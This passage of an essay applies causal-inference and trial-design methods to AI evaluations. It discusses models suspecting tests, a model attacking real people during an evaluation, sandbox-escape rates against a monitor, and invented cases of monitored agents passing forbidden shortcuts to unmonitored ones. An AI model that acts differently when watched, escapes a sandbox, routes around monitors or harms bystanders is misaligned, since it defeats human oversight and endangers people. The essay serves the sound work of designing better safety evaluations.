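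Their case looks stronger if the more harmful treatment is also the better one. Suppose the second treatment instead cured 85% of patients and killed 15%. Half of those it killed would have lived, so the harm would be 7.5%. An agent with λ above two thirds would choose the first treatment, and five more patients in every hundred would die. A defender could say that doctors have a special duty not to kill, and many people feel that way. But the patients cannot know which group they belong to, and most would probably choose the higher chance of survival.

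For AI systems, identifying harm may be more useful than penalising it. If an update lowers the total number of bad outcomes but might have caused some new ones, developers have reason to look for the people affected, but they don't have to give up the update.

### Experiments on subjects who suspect a test

Drug trials usually don't tell patients whether they are getting the drug, because people may behave differently if they know. AI developers have a similar problem but no simple way to hide the test from a model. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, in 96% of runs of one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator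 was reading its thoughts.

That figure shows how often the suspicion occurs, but measuring its effect requires an experiment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's own report on the model. Anthropic had a judge score each audit transcript for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The score also includes a causal claim, that treating the situation as a test shaped the choice, which the judge infers from evidence about one run, with no second run for comparison.

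*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, examines agents on long tasks that present them with a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved worse in evaluations than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for. Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Announcing an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

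The null result should be interpreted carefully, because an announcement can affect only the runs in which the agent did not already suspect a test. Suppose a model already treats 95% of runs as tests, and believing it is being tested changes its success rate by 20 percentage points. The announcement could then change its belief in only 5% of runs, which would change the overall success rate by one point. To measure the effect of the belief, researchers would have to remove it in some runs. Anthropic has tried this by altering the activations of an earlier Claude model.

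Psychologists would recognize the finding about objectives. Martin Orne argued in 1962 that people in experiments try to work out the hypothesis and act accordingly, and he called the clues they use "demand characteristics". One response is to randomly vary a study's apparent purpose and see whether the results depend on it.

A developer comparing two training methods could also vary whether runs look like tests or real use. Suppose, with invented rates, that the old model breaks a rule in 10% of runs that look like tests and 12% of runs that look like real use, while the new model does so in 2% and 11%. The improvement is eight percentage points in the runs that look like tests but only one point in the realistic runs, and the developer needs to know about that difference before release. The realistic runs would still be imitations, and a model that recognized them as such would have reassuringly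 low rates in both settings.

A model's written reasoning about a test may not explain its behaviour. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. If believing the targets were simulated fully explained the attacks, they should have stopped in those cases. The investigators advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

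Randomisation also protects only the comparison that researchers randomised. In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. Ifeng gives a success rate of 45% for Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring how well a model can evade a monitor once it tries, but each model chose which runs to attempt. If Mythos 5.2 mainly refused the runs in which it would have been caught, the comparison exaggerates how much better it has become at escaping.

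### When agents affect one another

Epidemiologists constantly deal with interference, in which treating one subject changes another's outcome. Vaccinating one child, for example, also protects classmates. Interference will also be common among AI agents that share files, tools or a budget.

Suppose a company wants to know whether monitoring stops its coding agents from taking forbidden shortcuts. It assigns a monitor to a random half of the agents in each team. The monitored agents learn to pass difficult jobs to unmonitored ones, which take the shortcuts instead.

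| Invented rates of shortcuts | Monitored agents | Other agents | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents monitored | | 7% | 7% |
| Half monitored | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| All monitored | 6% | | 6% |

Within the trial, monitoring appears to prevent ten shortcuts in every hundred jobs. Across the whole team, monitoring half the agents prevents none, and monitoring all of them prevents one. The random assignment was sound, but the monitored agents affected the comparison group, so that group did not show what would happen without monitoring.

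Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran described a design for this problem in 2008, with vaccines in mind. Researchers first assign whole groups at random to different levels of coverage, then choose at random which individuals in each group to treat. The company would compare teams in which none, half or all of the agents have monitors. It could then estimate separately how a monitor affects the agent it watches and how it affects the other agents on the team.

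Randomizing whole teams instead of individual agents requires a much larger experiment. If agents in a team strongly affect one another, a thousand agents in ten teams may provide little more information than ten independent observations. The teams also must not affect one another, which is easier to arrange inside one company than on the open internet, where agents from different developers bid in the same auctions and read one another's posts.
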